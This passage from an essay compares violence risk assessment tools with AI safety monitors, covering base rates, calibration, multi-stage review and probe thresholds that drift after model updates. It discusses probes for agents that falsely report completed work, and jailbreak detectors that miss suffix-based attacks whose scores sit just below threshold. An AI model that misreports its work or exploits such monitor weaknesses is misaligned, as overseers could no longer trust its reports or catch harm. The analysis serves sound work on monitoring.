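The first factor on the right is the odds of harm before the test. The second, the likelihood ratio, is the number by which a flag multiplies those odds. For the tools in Fazel and colleagues' review, it is 0.92 / 0.64, or about 1.4. A flag raised the probability of violence only from 32% to about 40%, while the absence of a flag lowered it to about 9%.

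When harm is rare, the first factor matters most. Buchanan (2008), in *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients*, shows this for the VRAG, using a sensitivity of 0.73 and a specificity of 0.63. If 17% of patients become violent, a hospital must detain 3.5 people to prevent one from being violent. If only 3.6% do, the six-month rate of serious assault in a large American study of patients, it must detain 15. Raising the tool's sensitivity by a fifth would lower that number only to 13. By the same formula, halving the false-positive rate would lower it to about eight, because nearly all of the people tested are harmless.

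Harmful sessions with an AI model may be far rarer than this. Suppose a developer runs a probe on 10 million sessions, of which one in 100,000 is harmful. The probe catches 90% of the harmful sessions and flags 1% of the harmless ones, which would be very good compared with the probes described so far. It raises 90 correct alarms and 99,999 false ones. A flag multiplies the odds that a session is harmful by 90, but fewer than one in 1,100 flagged sessions is harmful. At five minutes each, reviewing the alarms would take more than 8,000 hours.

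For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about nine in a million. Published tests seldom use rates close to that, and detection can drop sharply even at much higher rates. Zhang and colleagues tested probes for agents' false reports about their own work. They replayed the agents' transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read its activations. The probe for outright false claims had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probes caught far more at 1%, but even that rate means 100,000 false alarms in 10 million sessions.

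### Adding a second stage

To reduce false alarms, we could send every alarm to a second, more careful monitor. Suppose this monitor keeps 90% of the correct alarms and removes 99% of the false ones. The table also shows the results of adding a third monitor with the same rates.

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
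| Flagged by the first stage | 90 | 99,999 | 0.09% |
| Still flagged after the second | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| Still flagged after a third | 73 | 10 | 88% |

A second stage reduces the reviewers' work by about 99% but misses nine more sessions. The second monitor can also be slow and expensive to run, because it examines only 1% of the traffic.

The calculation depends on how the second monitor performs on sessions that the first has already flagged. Developers usually know only how it performs on harmless sessions in general. The two figures are the same if the monitors' errors are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. In practice, both monitors may flag the same harmless sessions. For example, a probe and a text monitor could both flag a thriller writer's request for a convincing poisoning scene.

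Suppose that each monitor has a false-positive rate of 1%, but half of its false alarms come from the same harmless sessions, which always trigger both monitors. The second stage then removes only about half of the false alarms, leaving about 50,000 instead of 1,000, and the share of alarms that are correct is 0.16% instead of 7.5%. Shared errors on harmful sessions are helpful. If the second monitor misses only sessions that the first has already missed, all 90 correct alarms remain.

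The evidence on people gives little reason to assume that two monitors make independent errors. Buchanan notes that combining the results of several violence risk instruments seems not to help, as one would expect if they mostly draw on the same facts about a patient. A probe uses activations and a text monitor uses text, but the activations are computed from the text. False alarms also clustered in one of Gao's tests. At a threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate, a text-based monitor wrongly flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14.3% of those involving the messaging program Slack. Only two of the false alarms involved Slack, so this is more an illustration than a measurement. A developer can avoid assuming independence by testing the second monitor on a large sample of the first one's actual alarms.

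### Estimating how rare the harm is

The figure of one in 100,000 was an assumption, and an ordinary safety test could not confirm it. At that rate, a test of 1,000 sessions would have a 99% chance of finding no harm. A developer would need about 300,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluations usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

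Their solution is to measure more than whether a query produced the bad behaviour once. The same query can give different answers each time, so it has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour. A query that fails 999 times in 1,000 looks safe in a normal test, but over a large enough number of queries even such small chances add up. If query *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the chance of at least one bad answer among *n* queries is

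1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Most of this risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). They find that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is roughly linear in that score. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it to estimate the highest score in a much larger set of queries.

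Misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is good for an extrapolation of this size, but when harm is rare, the share of alarms that are correct (the positive predictive value) is nearly proportional to the base rate, so a tenfold error in the base rate produces a roughly tenfold error in that share. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers. Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, because this took less computation than sampling and judging thousands of full answers.

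### When one session gives many chances for a false alarm

A false-positive rate means little unless the developer says what it is a percentage of. Many probes produce a new score at every step of an agent's work, and one high score is enough to stop the task. If each check has a false-positive rate *f* and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks of a harmless task is

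1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Gao calculates that if errors are independent, a false alarm rate of 5% per check becomes 22.6% over five checks, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. If they are not independent, the rate over ten checks can be anywhere from 5%, when the same harmless tasks set off every check, to 50%, when no task sets off more than one. The developer can't tell which is the case from more data on single checks, and so has to count false alarms per task.

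Zhang and colleagues counted detections per transcript but set the false-positive rate per turn. At their 2% setting, an honest transcript with ten independent turns would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. Their figures therefore make the probe look more usable than it would be for someone reviewing whole transcripts.

Gao also works out how many harmless cases a developer needs to set a threshold with confidence. Suppose that the developer places the threshold at the highest score among *m* independent harmless cases. The true false-positive rate exceeds 5% only if all *m* scores happened to fall in the lower 95% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.95 to the power *m*. For this to be no more than 5%,

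m ≥ log(0.05) / log(0.95)

which gives 59 cases. The same calculation gives 299 cases for a 1% rate and about 333,000 for the rate of nine in a million in the earlier example. A larger sample also permits a lower threshold, which catches more harm. With 372 harmless cases, Gao could set a 5% threshold at the twelfth-highest score instead of the highest.

These cases must be independent, so ten attempts at one task do not count as ten cases. Gao could not set a threshold for the web agent because there were only 23 independent harmless task templates, and even a 10% false-positive rate requires 29. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm, despite an AUC of 0.874. A careless report might have described this as a false-positive rate of zero.

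Even with enough cases, a high AUC does not ensure that the monitor catches anything at the chosen threshold. In Gao's test with planted instructions, the agent made ten attempts at each task. A probe on the average activation had an AUC of 0.922 for single attempts. At its 5% setting, it caught none of the 38 cases in which at least one attempt was unsafe. The threshold was too high for the test cases, so the probe also raised no false alarms. At the 10% setting, it caught four of the 38. With so few cases, slightly under the minimum of 40 that Gao had planned for, the true detection rate at the 5% setting could still be as high as about 8%.

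The study's main probe was a different one, and it caught only two of the 38 at the same setting. Its 10% threshold flagged too many harmless cases (18.7%), which suggests that the test cases differed from those used to set the threshold.

Because AUC also covers thresholds that nobody would use, a probe with a lower AUC can be a better monitor. In one experiment, Gao trained a probe to do well only at false-positive rates of up to 10%. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of target cases instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. Training for the intended range doesn't always help, though. A version aimed at 5% caught 57% instead of 72%.

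### What each mistake costs

Where the threshold should lie depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *c* be the cost of a false alarm and *m* now the cost of a missed harm. If a case has a probability *q* of being harmful, ignoring it has an expected cost of *qm*, while acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*c*. Acting is cheaper when

q > c / (c + m)

This assumes that acting prevents the harm and that a correct alarm has no downside, which makes the threshold somewhat too low. A hospital that detained everyone in FoVOx's high-risk band, which starts at 20%, would be treating a violent offence as four times as bad as an unnecessary detention. Detaining everyone above 5% would mean treating it as 19 times as bad.

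The same reasoning applies to the Baxstrom patients. If 20% of a group will be violent, holding the whole group is justified only if releasing one violent patient is at least four times as bad as confining a peaceful one, in this case for 14 years on average. The rule based on age and criminal record would correctly identify 11 violent patients but raise 25 false alarms, so it beats predicting that nobody will be violent if missing a violent patient is more than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Steadman contrasts such practices with the maxim in criminal law that it is better to let 1,000 guilty people go free than to imprison one innocent person. Taken literally, the maxim would require a probability of 99.9%, and no violence risk assessment comes close to that.

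In the AI example, a flag that is right about once in 1,100 times is still worth reviewing if missing a harmful session is more than 1,111 times as bad as doing a review. That is plausible if the review takes five minutes and the harm is a serious cyberattack. It is much less plausible that missing the attack is 1,111 times as bad as wrongly cutting off a user, so the same score may justify reviewing a session but not cutting the user off.

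To choose between two thresholds, a developer has to compare the extra harm caught with the extra false alarms. If Zhang and colleagues' detection rates applied to the 10 million sessions, with false positives counted per session, moving from the 1% setting to the 2% setting would catch about 38 more harmful sessions and add 100,000 false alarms, or roughly 2,600 per extra catch. The 1% setting itself produces about 5,300 false alarms per catch. A developer who finds the 1% setting worthwhile should therefore prefer the 2% setting, provided that the reviewers can handle twice as many alarms.

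Harms also differ in severity. Large and Nielssen (2018), in *Probability and loss*, object that risk assessment deals mainly with the probability of harm and leaves out its extent. A tool that predicts "violence" gives the same score to a 5% chance of a slap and a 5% chance of a murder. A probe for deception likewise doesn't show whether the lie conceals a skipped test or a stolen password, so the developer has to get that information from elsewhere, such as the permissions the agent holds.

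Setting the threshold requires a judgment about how harmful each kind of error is, so the person who calculates the score probably shouldn't set it. In his 1981 monograph *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior*, Monahan advised clinicians to state a probability, such as a 50% chance of an assault within two weeks, and let legislators and judges decide whether it was high enough. At the time, no American state had specified the probability needed to commit someone as dangerous, so Monahan suggested that clinicians write to the local judge, explain the threshold they were using and ask to be corrected if it was wrong.

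Without such guidance, assessors may consider the consequences for themselves. *Risky Business* describes the publicity and lawsuits that can follow when a patient whom a clinician judged safe becomes violent. One forensic hospital dismissed administrators after a patient escaped, even though he harmed nobody. A clinician who wrongly calls someone dangerous faces little of this, because a court makes the final decision and the patient, once confined, has little chance to prove the forecast wrong. Little research has measured how strongly these pressures affect assessments.

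An AI developer may face the opposite pressure. Reviewers who read flagged sessions see every false alarm, and users complain when a monitor interrupts harmless work, but the developer may never learn of a deception the monitor missed. A developer who sets the threshold based on the mistakes it can see is likely to set it too high.

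## Turning a score into a probability that holds elsewhere

A rule such as "detain anyone whose risk is above 20%" makes sense only if about 20 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 20% become violent. Researchers seldom check this property, called calibration. Only one of the 50 studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed reported it, and reporting it is still uncommon in studies of newer methods. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies, of which eight reported calibration and three tested a model on people from a different place or period.

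### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

Suppose researchers in Country A build a tool that puts each person's risk of violence at either 40% or 10%. They test it on 1,000 people in Country A and 900 people in Country B, where violence is less common.

| Predicted risk | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 500 people, 200 violent (40%) | 400 people, 80 violent (20%) |
| 10% | 500 people, 50 violent (10%) | 500 people, 20 violent (4%) |

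In both countries, 80% of the violent people and 40% of the non-violent people have the high score. The tool therefore ranks people equally well in both, with an AUC of 0.70. But its probabilities are at least double the actual risk in Country B, and a court there that detained everyone with a predicted risk above 30% would detain 400 people whose actual risk was 20%.

*Calibration in the large* compares the number of harmful cases with the number predicted. The tool predicts 210 violent people in Country B (40% of 400 plus 10% of 500), but 100 people are actually violent, so the ratio of actual to predicted cases is 0.48. Some papers report this ratio, which is ideally 1, while others report a difference on a logarithmic scale, which is ideally 0.

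The *calibration slope* measures whether the predictions are spread out by the right amount. Researchers convert each probability *q* to its log odds, log[*q* / (1 − *q*)], and estimate how much the actual log odds rise when the predicted log odds rise by one. In Country B the slope is 1 because the tool correctly predicts that the odds of violence are six times as high for people with the high score as for people with the low score, even though both predicted probabilities are wrong.

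A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. If 35% and 15% of the two groups in Country A had become violent, the predicted total of 250 would still be right, but the slope would be 0.62. COVR had this problem with new patients, since its low-risk group was more violent than predicted and its high-risk group was less violent.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the person becomes violent and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. The tool's Brier score in Country B is 0.112. Giving everyone there the base rate of 11% would score 0.099, so the tool's probabilities are less accurate than the base rate alone, even though its ranking is useful.

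The probabilities in this example are simple to correct. The overall odds of violence are 250 to 750 in Country A and 100 to 800 in Country B, so Country B's odds are 0.375 times Country A's. Multiplying each person's odds by 0.375 changes the 40% probabilities to 20% and the 10% probabilities to 4%, and lowers the Brier score to 0.092.

Brier scores also fall when the outcome is rarer, so they mean little without a comparison. *Development and Validation of a Prediction Tool for Reoffending Risk* reports a score of 0.05 for violent reoffending within one year of a domestic violence arrest and 0.10 within five years. The lower one-year score doesn't necessarily mean better forecasts, since fewer people reoffend in one year than in five. It is more informative that both scores were lower than those from giving everyone the average risk.

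### The same Static-99R score in different samples

Static-99R, a revised version of Static-99, scores a man who has committed a sexual offence on ten facts, such as his age and criminal record, and adds up the points. *Absolute recidivism rates predicted by Static-99R and Static-2002R sex offender risk assessment* (Helmus, Hanson and colleagues, 2012) combined results from 23 samples with 8,106 offenders. Across samples, the scale ranked offenders with very consistent accuracy, but the proportion who reoffended at a given score varied widely.

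*Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism Among Men Charged or Convicted* (Helmus, 2021) gives the usual estimates, which range from 1% to 53% of men facing a new charge or conviction for a sexual offence within five years, depending on their score. Nobody fully understands why men with the same score reoffend at different rates in different samples. Differences in the year of release, the type of offence and the definition of reoffending explain little of the variation. The leading explanation is that risk factors the scale doesn't count are more common in some samples than in others.

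Overall reoffending rates also differ between samples. An early review of 61 studies found that 13% of sexual offenders committed another sexual offence within four to five years. In more representative samples the five-year rate is about 7%, and a study of over 17,000 men in Texas found 4%. Helmus points out that researchers get their richest data from places that hold high-risk people, such as prisons and intensive treatment programmes. Probabilities based on such data will be too high for most other offenders.

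For many decisions this does little harm. A probation service that can treat only 50 men needs only a ranking to find the 50 at highest risk. But for civil commitment, the law usually sets an absolute level of risk. In Washington state, the court must find that the man is more likely than not to reoffend (a probability above 50%). The highest estimate for Static-99R is 53%, so a small difference between samples could move a man's estimate above or below that threshold. Helmus finds it ironic that one of the most severe restrictions of liberty depends on the least reliable information these scales provide.

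### Taking OxRec from Sweden to other countries

Researchers have checked and repaired the calibration of the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OxRec) in several countries. OxRec uses 14 facts, including age, previous violent crime, employment and drug use, to estimate the risk that someone released from prison will commit a violent offence within one or two years. Its developers built it from Swedish records of about 37,000 released prisoners. The formula is

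risk = 1 − S^exp(L)

Here L is the sum of the person's weighted facts, and S is the share of people with an L of 0 who commit no violent offence in the period. In Sweden, S is 0.6775 over two years, so a person with an L of 0 has a 32% risk of committing a violent offence in that time.

| Where tested | People | Violent reoffending | AUC | Original predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (new sample) | – | 21% in two years | 0.76 | – |
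| Netherlands | 9,072 | 16% in two years | 0.68 | Too high |
| England | 1,770 | 43% in two years | 0.71 | Too low |
| Tajikistan | 970 | 15% in one year | 0.69 | Too low |

Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019) carried out the Dutch test in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*. They kept the relative weights of the facts but raised S to 0.7810, which lowered predicted risk overall. They also multiplied L by 0.7644, which corrected the slope by moving the predictions closer together. The table shows the two-year risk before and after both changes.

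| Sum of weighted facts (L) | Swedish formula | Dutch formula |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 13% | 11% |
| 0 | 32% | 22% |
| 1 | 65% | 41% |

The Swedish formula's predictions were close to the actual reoffending rates for low-risk prisoners but far too high for high-risk ones. Recalibration kept the prisoners in the same order, so it could not improve the AUC, but it changed who counted as high risk. At a threshold of 30%, the recalibrated Dutch version flagged only 12% of the prisoners who went on to reoffend violently.

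The researchers also tested OxRec on 6,329 Dutch offenders on probation, of whom 11% reoffended violently within two years. This group needed a different S and multiplier from the prisoners, although both groups came from the same country and the same two years. A label such as "validated in the Netherlands" is therefore incomplete, because an assessor also needs to know which group the tool was validated on.

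In England, the actual risk of violent reoffending was two to three times the predicted risk. The Swedish developers had counted convictions, while Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, also counted people whom the police suspected of a violent offence. Official reoffending statistics are similar in the two countries, so the different definitions probably explain most of the gap. Dickson, Short and colleagues, in *External validation of a risk assessment tool (OxRec) of violent reoffending*, plan a larger English test that defines violent reoffending as the Swedish study did.

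A formula can be miscalibrated in a new population even when the base rate is similar. Tajikistan's one-year reoffending rate was close to Sweden's, 15% against 12%, but the predictions for Tajik prisoners were still too low. In *Predicting Violent Reoffending in Individuals Released From Prison in a Lower-Middle-Income Country*, Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2022) found that only 8% of the Tajik prisoners had a previous violent conviction, compared with 53% in Sweden, and that far more of them had jobs. Both differences lowered their predicted risk.

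In Tajikistan, the researchers had to change the two numbers and also estimate a new weight for time spent in prison, perhaps because a mass amnesty in 2019 had released many people early. The final Brier score was 0.12. Giving every prisoner the average risk would have scored 0.126, so the individual forecasts added little by this measure, although their AUC was 0.70.

Refitting a formula to a group makes its predictions match that group's outcomes almost automatically, so good calibration in that group is weak evidence until someone tests the refitted formula on people released later.

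### Applying a group's rate to one person

Some psychologists object that even a well-calibrated rate is useless in an individual case. Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke made this argument in 2007, using the VRAG among other tools. Of the 116 men in its fifth risk category, 35% became violent again. They calculated a margin of error with a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

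[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of people, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* at 0.35 and *n* at 116, the interval runs from 27% to 44%. For an individual, they set *n* to 1, which widened the interval to 3%–91%. The intervals for all nine categories overlapped almost completely, and they concluded that the results were virtually meaningless for individuals.

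Many people in the field accepted the argument, and some advised assessors to stop reporting individual risks. If it were right, it would also undermine much of medicine and insurance. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, reply that the argument rests on statistical mistakes. Wilson's formula gives a range for an unknown rate, and *n* is the number of observations behind the estimate, so setting *n* to 1 discards 115 of the 116 men.

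Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, explains the mistake with a card game that Hart and colleagues had used. A player wins unless the dealer draws a diamond. For a single deal, Hart and colleagues put the chance of winning at 75%, with an interval from 12% to 99%. But a player who knows that a quarter of the pack is diamonds knows that his chance is exactly 75%, and is unsure only whether he will win this deal.

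To show that such a probability is useful, Mossman imagines two sisters, Mary and Kathy, who bet on pennies drawn from nine jars, with numbers taken from the VRAG's nine categories. Of 111 pennies drawn from the fourth jar, about 17% came from the Denver mint, so Mary considers 17 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the next penny is from Denver. She can't predict the next penny, but she would be foolish to treat every price from 1 to 86 cents as equally reasonable. Those prices match the interval that Hart and colleagues gave for this category, 1% to 86%.

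Kathy would gladly buy Mary's ticket for 17 cents. She knows that the share of Denver pennies rises steadily from the first jar to the ninth, so she uses the results from all the jars to estimate that this one's share is between 16% and 24%. The sisters have seen the same draws and neither has made a mistake, but they give the same penny different probabilities.

Dawid (*On Individual Risk*, 2014) examines the idea that each person has a risk of their own. In the brain-scan study by Aharoni and colleagues, the police rearrested 52% of the offenders with low activity in the anterior cingulate and 31% of those with high activity. A forecaster who knows that a man has low activity might say 52%, while one who hasn't seen the scan would give a lower figure. Dawid concludes that an individual risk is always relative to a stated body of information, and that we usually can't calculate a single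 correct value.

Hart and colleagues were right that members of a group can differ in risk. As Imrey and Dawid note, a group's risk is the average of its members' risks. A rate of 35% could mean that every man has a 35% risk, or that half have a 10% risk and half a 60% risk. Wilson's formula cannot distinguish these cases, whatever value of *n* is used. An assessor can honestly tell a court that 35% of men with this score became violent, but not that the score measures this man's own tendency.

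A developer can measure a language model's risk on a given prompt directly by running the prompt repeatedly. In a live session, though, the developer sees the conversation unfold only once, much as a court sees how each person's life turns out only once.

### Equal calibration and unequal errors

Calibration can also conflict with equal false positive rates across groups, another property people want from a risk score. COMPAS is commercial software that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of several thousand people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among defendants with no new charge, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white defendants as medium or high risk.

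Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that its ratings meant much the same for both groups. Of the defendants rated medium or high, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white ones reoffended. Both sets of figures come from the same data. Overall, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones faced new charges, so the groups had different base rates.

A simplified example shows why the two results go together. Suppose a tool gives each person a risk of either 60% or 20%, and both probabilities are exactly right in each of two groups of 1,000 people. Suppose also that a court flags everyone rated 60%.

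| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 60% | 250 people, 150 reoffend | 750 people, 450 reoffend |
| Score of 20% | 750 people, 150 reoffend | 250 people, 50 reoffend |
| Base rate | 30% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 100 of 700 (14%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Sensitivity | 150 of 300 (50%) | 450 of 500 (90%) |

The tool treats people with the same score identically, but a harmless person in Group B is four times as likely to be flagged as a harmless person in the other group. This is because more people in Group B have the high score, and in both groups 40% of people with that score are harmless.

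In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that no cleverer score can escape this conflict. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *a* the average predicted probability among people who reoffend and *b* the average among people who don't. If the score is calibrated, the average prediction for the whole group equals its base rate:

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* = *p*, and therefore *b* = *p*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *p*)

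Now suppose that *a* and *b* are the same in two groups with different base rates. Because *p* / (1 − *p*) differs between the groups, the equation can hold in both only if 1 − *a* is zero. Then *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so the score predicts every case perfectly.

The proof concerns average scores. A score with many levels may have equal false-positive rates and equal sensitivity across groups at one threshold, but by Bayes' theorem its flags will then be right more often in the group with the higher base rate. A court could also use a different threshold for each group, but it would then treat two people with the same risk differently. Choosing between these options requires a judgment about fairness that can't be derived from statistics.

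Uneven policing can also distort recorded base rates, so a score can be calibrated to charges in both groups and still exaggerate one group's offending. Beaudry and colleagues add that studies of COMPAS and similar tools have tended not to report calibration.

The same arithmetic would apply to a probe for harmful requests. If such requests are more common among people who ask about computer security, a calibrated probe will usually flag a larger share of the harmless people in that group than of harmless people elsewhere. A developer who reports only one false-positive rate for all users would miss this difference.

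### What a model update does to a threshold

A prison system might use the same version of OxRec for years, but AI developers often replace their models. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested what happens to a probe if nobody adjusts it after the model is updated. They trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. Then they applied the same probe and threshold to the next version of the model, running 18 tests on 16 updates of publicly available models.

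The false-positive rate changed most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when Mistral 7B went from a base model, which only continues text, to a version trained to follow instructions. Yet the AUC fell by only 0.0058, from 0.917 to 0.911, and no AUC in the 18 tests moved by more than that.

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, and 1% of them exceed the threshold. The threshold is then 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new average, and 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. The scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, so the AUC stays the same because the order of the scores hasn't changed. In practice, the spread of the scores often changes too. In 57 of 63 further comparisons, the changes in average and spread together predicted the change in the false-positive rate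 to within a factor of 1.5.

Most updates had a smaller effect than Mistral's. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests, which mainly compared base models with their instruction-following versions. The other nine tests mostly involved models that already followed instructions. The rate at least doubled in two of these, fell by more than half in one and stayed within a factor of two in the remaining six. A developer who updates a working chat assistant is in a situation closer to the second set of tests. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two sets, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference.

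The one large fall came after an update from one instruction-following version of Mistral to the next. The probe then raised hardly any false alarms, but its sensitivity dropped from 74% to 37%, and the AUC again barely changed. A developer who noticed only that complaints about false alarms had stopped might have thought the update had improved the probe.

Safety training can also push a threshold's false-positive rate far above its target. Shire and Kim briefly fine-tuned the Mistral base model on one of several datasets. After training on general instructions, the false-positive rate was at most 1.6 times its target at any layer, but after training on safety examples it reached 21 times the target at the worst layer.

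A developer can correct the threshold after a model update without any new labels. They keep a set of harmless prompts, run them through the updated model and move the threshold so that 1% of the prompts score above it again. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the average false-positive rate in each of the first nine tests to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. The developer can also use the stored prompts to check whether the threshold needs correcting. A check based on the average and spread of their scores detected 92% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, while a check based on AUC detected 2%.

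Resetting the threshold does not make the probe better at recognising harm. After the Mistral update, sensitivity appeared to rise from 40% to 79%, but only because the probe flagged many more prompts of every kind. Resetting the threshold restored the false-positive rate to 1% and lowered sensitivity to 35%, slightly below its level before the update.

A developer without stored harmless prompts might use recent traffic instead and have the probe flag a constant share of it. This works only if the proportion of harmful prompts stays the same. When that proportion rose from 1% to 5% in the researchers' tests, sensitivity fell to between 20% and 32%. Because the share of flagged prompts is held constant, it also wouldn't show the developer that harmful prompts had increased.

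### Curated prompts and real users

Stored prompts are useful only if they resemble what users write. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this with detectors for jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. They set thresholds to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of harmless instructions, then applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a chatbot.

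Their main detector compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless and malicious prompts. It flagged 12% to 27% of the real messages, depending on the model. A linear probe also missed the 5% target on all four models, as the table shows. The last two columns give the average detection rate across twelve kinds of jailbreak.

| Model | False positives on real messages, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks detected, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks detected, real-message threshold |
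|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 20% | 95% | 71% |
| Llama-3 | 12% | 88% | 68% |
| Mistral | 17% | 77% | 51% |
| Vicuna | 16% | 77% | 40% |

Setting the threshold on other real messages reduced the probe's false-positive rate to about 3–5%, but the probe missed many more jailbreaks. The high detection rates in the middle column had depended on flagging far more than 5% of ordinary users.

This threshold was based on only 200 Dolly prompts, so some error was to be expected, as with Gao's thresholds. But chance would rarely produce a rate above about 9%, and most of the results exceeded that. A likelier cause is that the probe was trained on other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. It gave new Dolly prompts unusually low scores, which made the threshold too low for prompts from other sources.

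A detector that performs well on average can also miss most cases of one kind. On Llama-2, the main detector had an AUC of 0.94 for jailbreaks that add a special string of text to the request. It caught only 11% of these prompts at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, but all of them at 7.6%. Their scores lay in a narrow band just below the threshold, so a small drift would determine whether the detector caught nearly all of them or almost none.

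### What a calibrated flag could claim

Both studies repaired a false-positive rate, which requires only harmless examples. To turn a score into a probability of harm, a developer also needs harmful examples and an estimate of how common they are. Shire and Kim trained their probes on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, which is a common choice. If such a probe gives a text a score of 0.82, and this is an accurate probability for that mixture, the odds of harm are about 4.6 to 1. If only one text in 100,000 is harmful in actual use, the correction from Country B changes the odds to 4.6 to 99,999, or a probability of about one in 22,000.

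Even this assumes that harmful and harmless texts in actual use get the same range of scores as those in training, which the results on real messages make doubtful. A more reliable approach is to check a random sample of sessions at each score level and count how many were harmful.

The result would be a frequency for a particular model version, group of users, period and outcome. For example, a developer might report that 3% of coding sessions scoring above 0.9 in November, all with one version of its assistant, contained a false claim of completed work. This figure also needs a margin of error. If reviewers had checked 1,000 of these sessions and found 30 false claims, Wilson's formula, with the number of sessions checked as *n*, would give a 95% confidence interval of 2.1% to 4.3%.

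The 3% would be a reasonable probability for the next such session if the developer knew nothing else about it. A reviewer who could see that the agent's tests had failed should use a higher figure. Someone would need to check the 3% again before applying it to medical conversations, to a different outcome such as sabotage, or to the version of the assistant released in December.

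## Risk that changes over time

Neither a rate such as 3% of coding sessions nor a FoVOx score shows when the harm will happen. Douglas and Skeem (2005), in *Violence Risk Assessment*, distinguish two meanings of "high risk". *Risk status* is how a person compares with other people, and it depends largely on static factors such as past violence. *Risk state* is how likely the same person is to become violent at a particular time, which also depends on things that change, such as anger, drug use or access to a weapon.

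The VRAG measures risk status. Its developers wrote that it could not predict when an offender might reoffend or show when his supervision should become stricter.

Changeable factors also change at different speeds. Hanson and Harris call factors such as impulsivity *stable* because they shift only gradually, and factors such as drug use *acute* because they can change within a day or even an hour. A probation officer who asks about a man's drinking every three months will miss most of his relapses. When Douglas and Skeem wrote, hardly anyone had measured how quickly these factors change.

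### From marker to cause

A factor that changes is not necessarily worth treating. Kraemer, Kazdin and colleagues (1997) proposed strict terms for different kinds of risk factor, and Douglas and Skeem apply them to violence. To count as a cause, a changeable factor must meet three conditions:

1. It comes before the violence and goes with a higher likelihood of it.
2. It can change, either by itself or through treatment.
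3. Changing it changes the likelihood of violence.

A past conviction can't change, so it can never meet the second condition and is a *fixed marker*. If a factor can change but changing it has no known effect on the outcome, it is a *variable marker*. Kraemer and colleagues base these labels on documented evidence, so a plausible causal explanation isn't enough.

Douglas and Skeem give drinking as an example. If alcohol weakens a patient's self-control and so leads to violence, helping him drink less will make him less violent. But he may drink because he spends his evenings with violent friends. In that case drinking is only a marker, and he will be just as dangerous if he stays sober in the same company.

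Most studies can't distinguish these possibilities because they measure each factor once. They may show that angry patients are more violent than calm ones, but not that an angry patient becomes less violent when he calms down. Hanson and Harris compared 400 sex offenders at two points in time and found that changes in anger and social influences improved the prediction of new sexual offences. However, they relied on supervising officers to remember each man's condition, sometimes up to five years earlier, and the officers knew who had reoffended.

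Treatment programmes already target changeable factors, but *Understanding dynamic risk factors for violence* reports a lack of evidence that changes in these factors reduce violent offending.

### A checklist for the next 24 hours

The Brøset Violence Checklist covers only the next 24 hours. A nurse notes whether the patient is confused, irritable, boisterous, verbally threatening, physically threatening or attacking objects. Each behaviour scores 1 if present and 0 if absent. A total of 0 means low risk, 1 or 2 moderate, and 3 or more high. If the staff know a patient well, a behaviour scores 1 only when it is worse than usual for that patient. Someone who is always confused therefore scores 0 for confusion until it increases, so the checklist measures risk state more than risk status.

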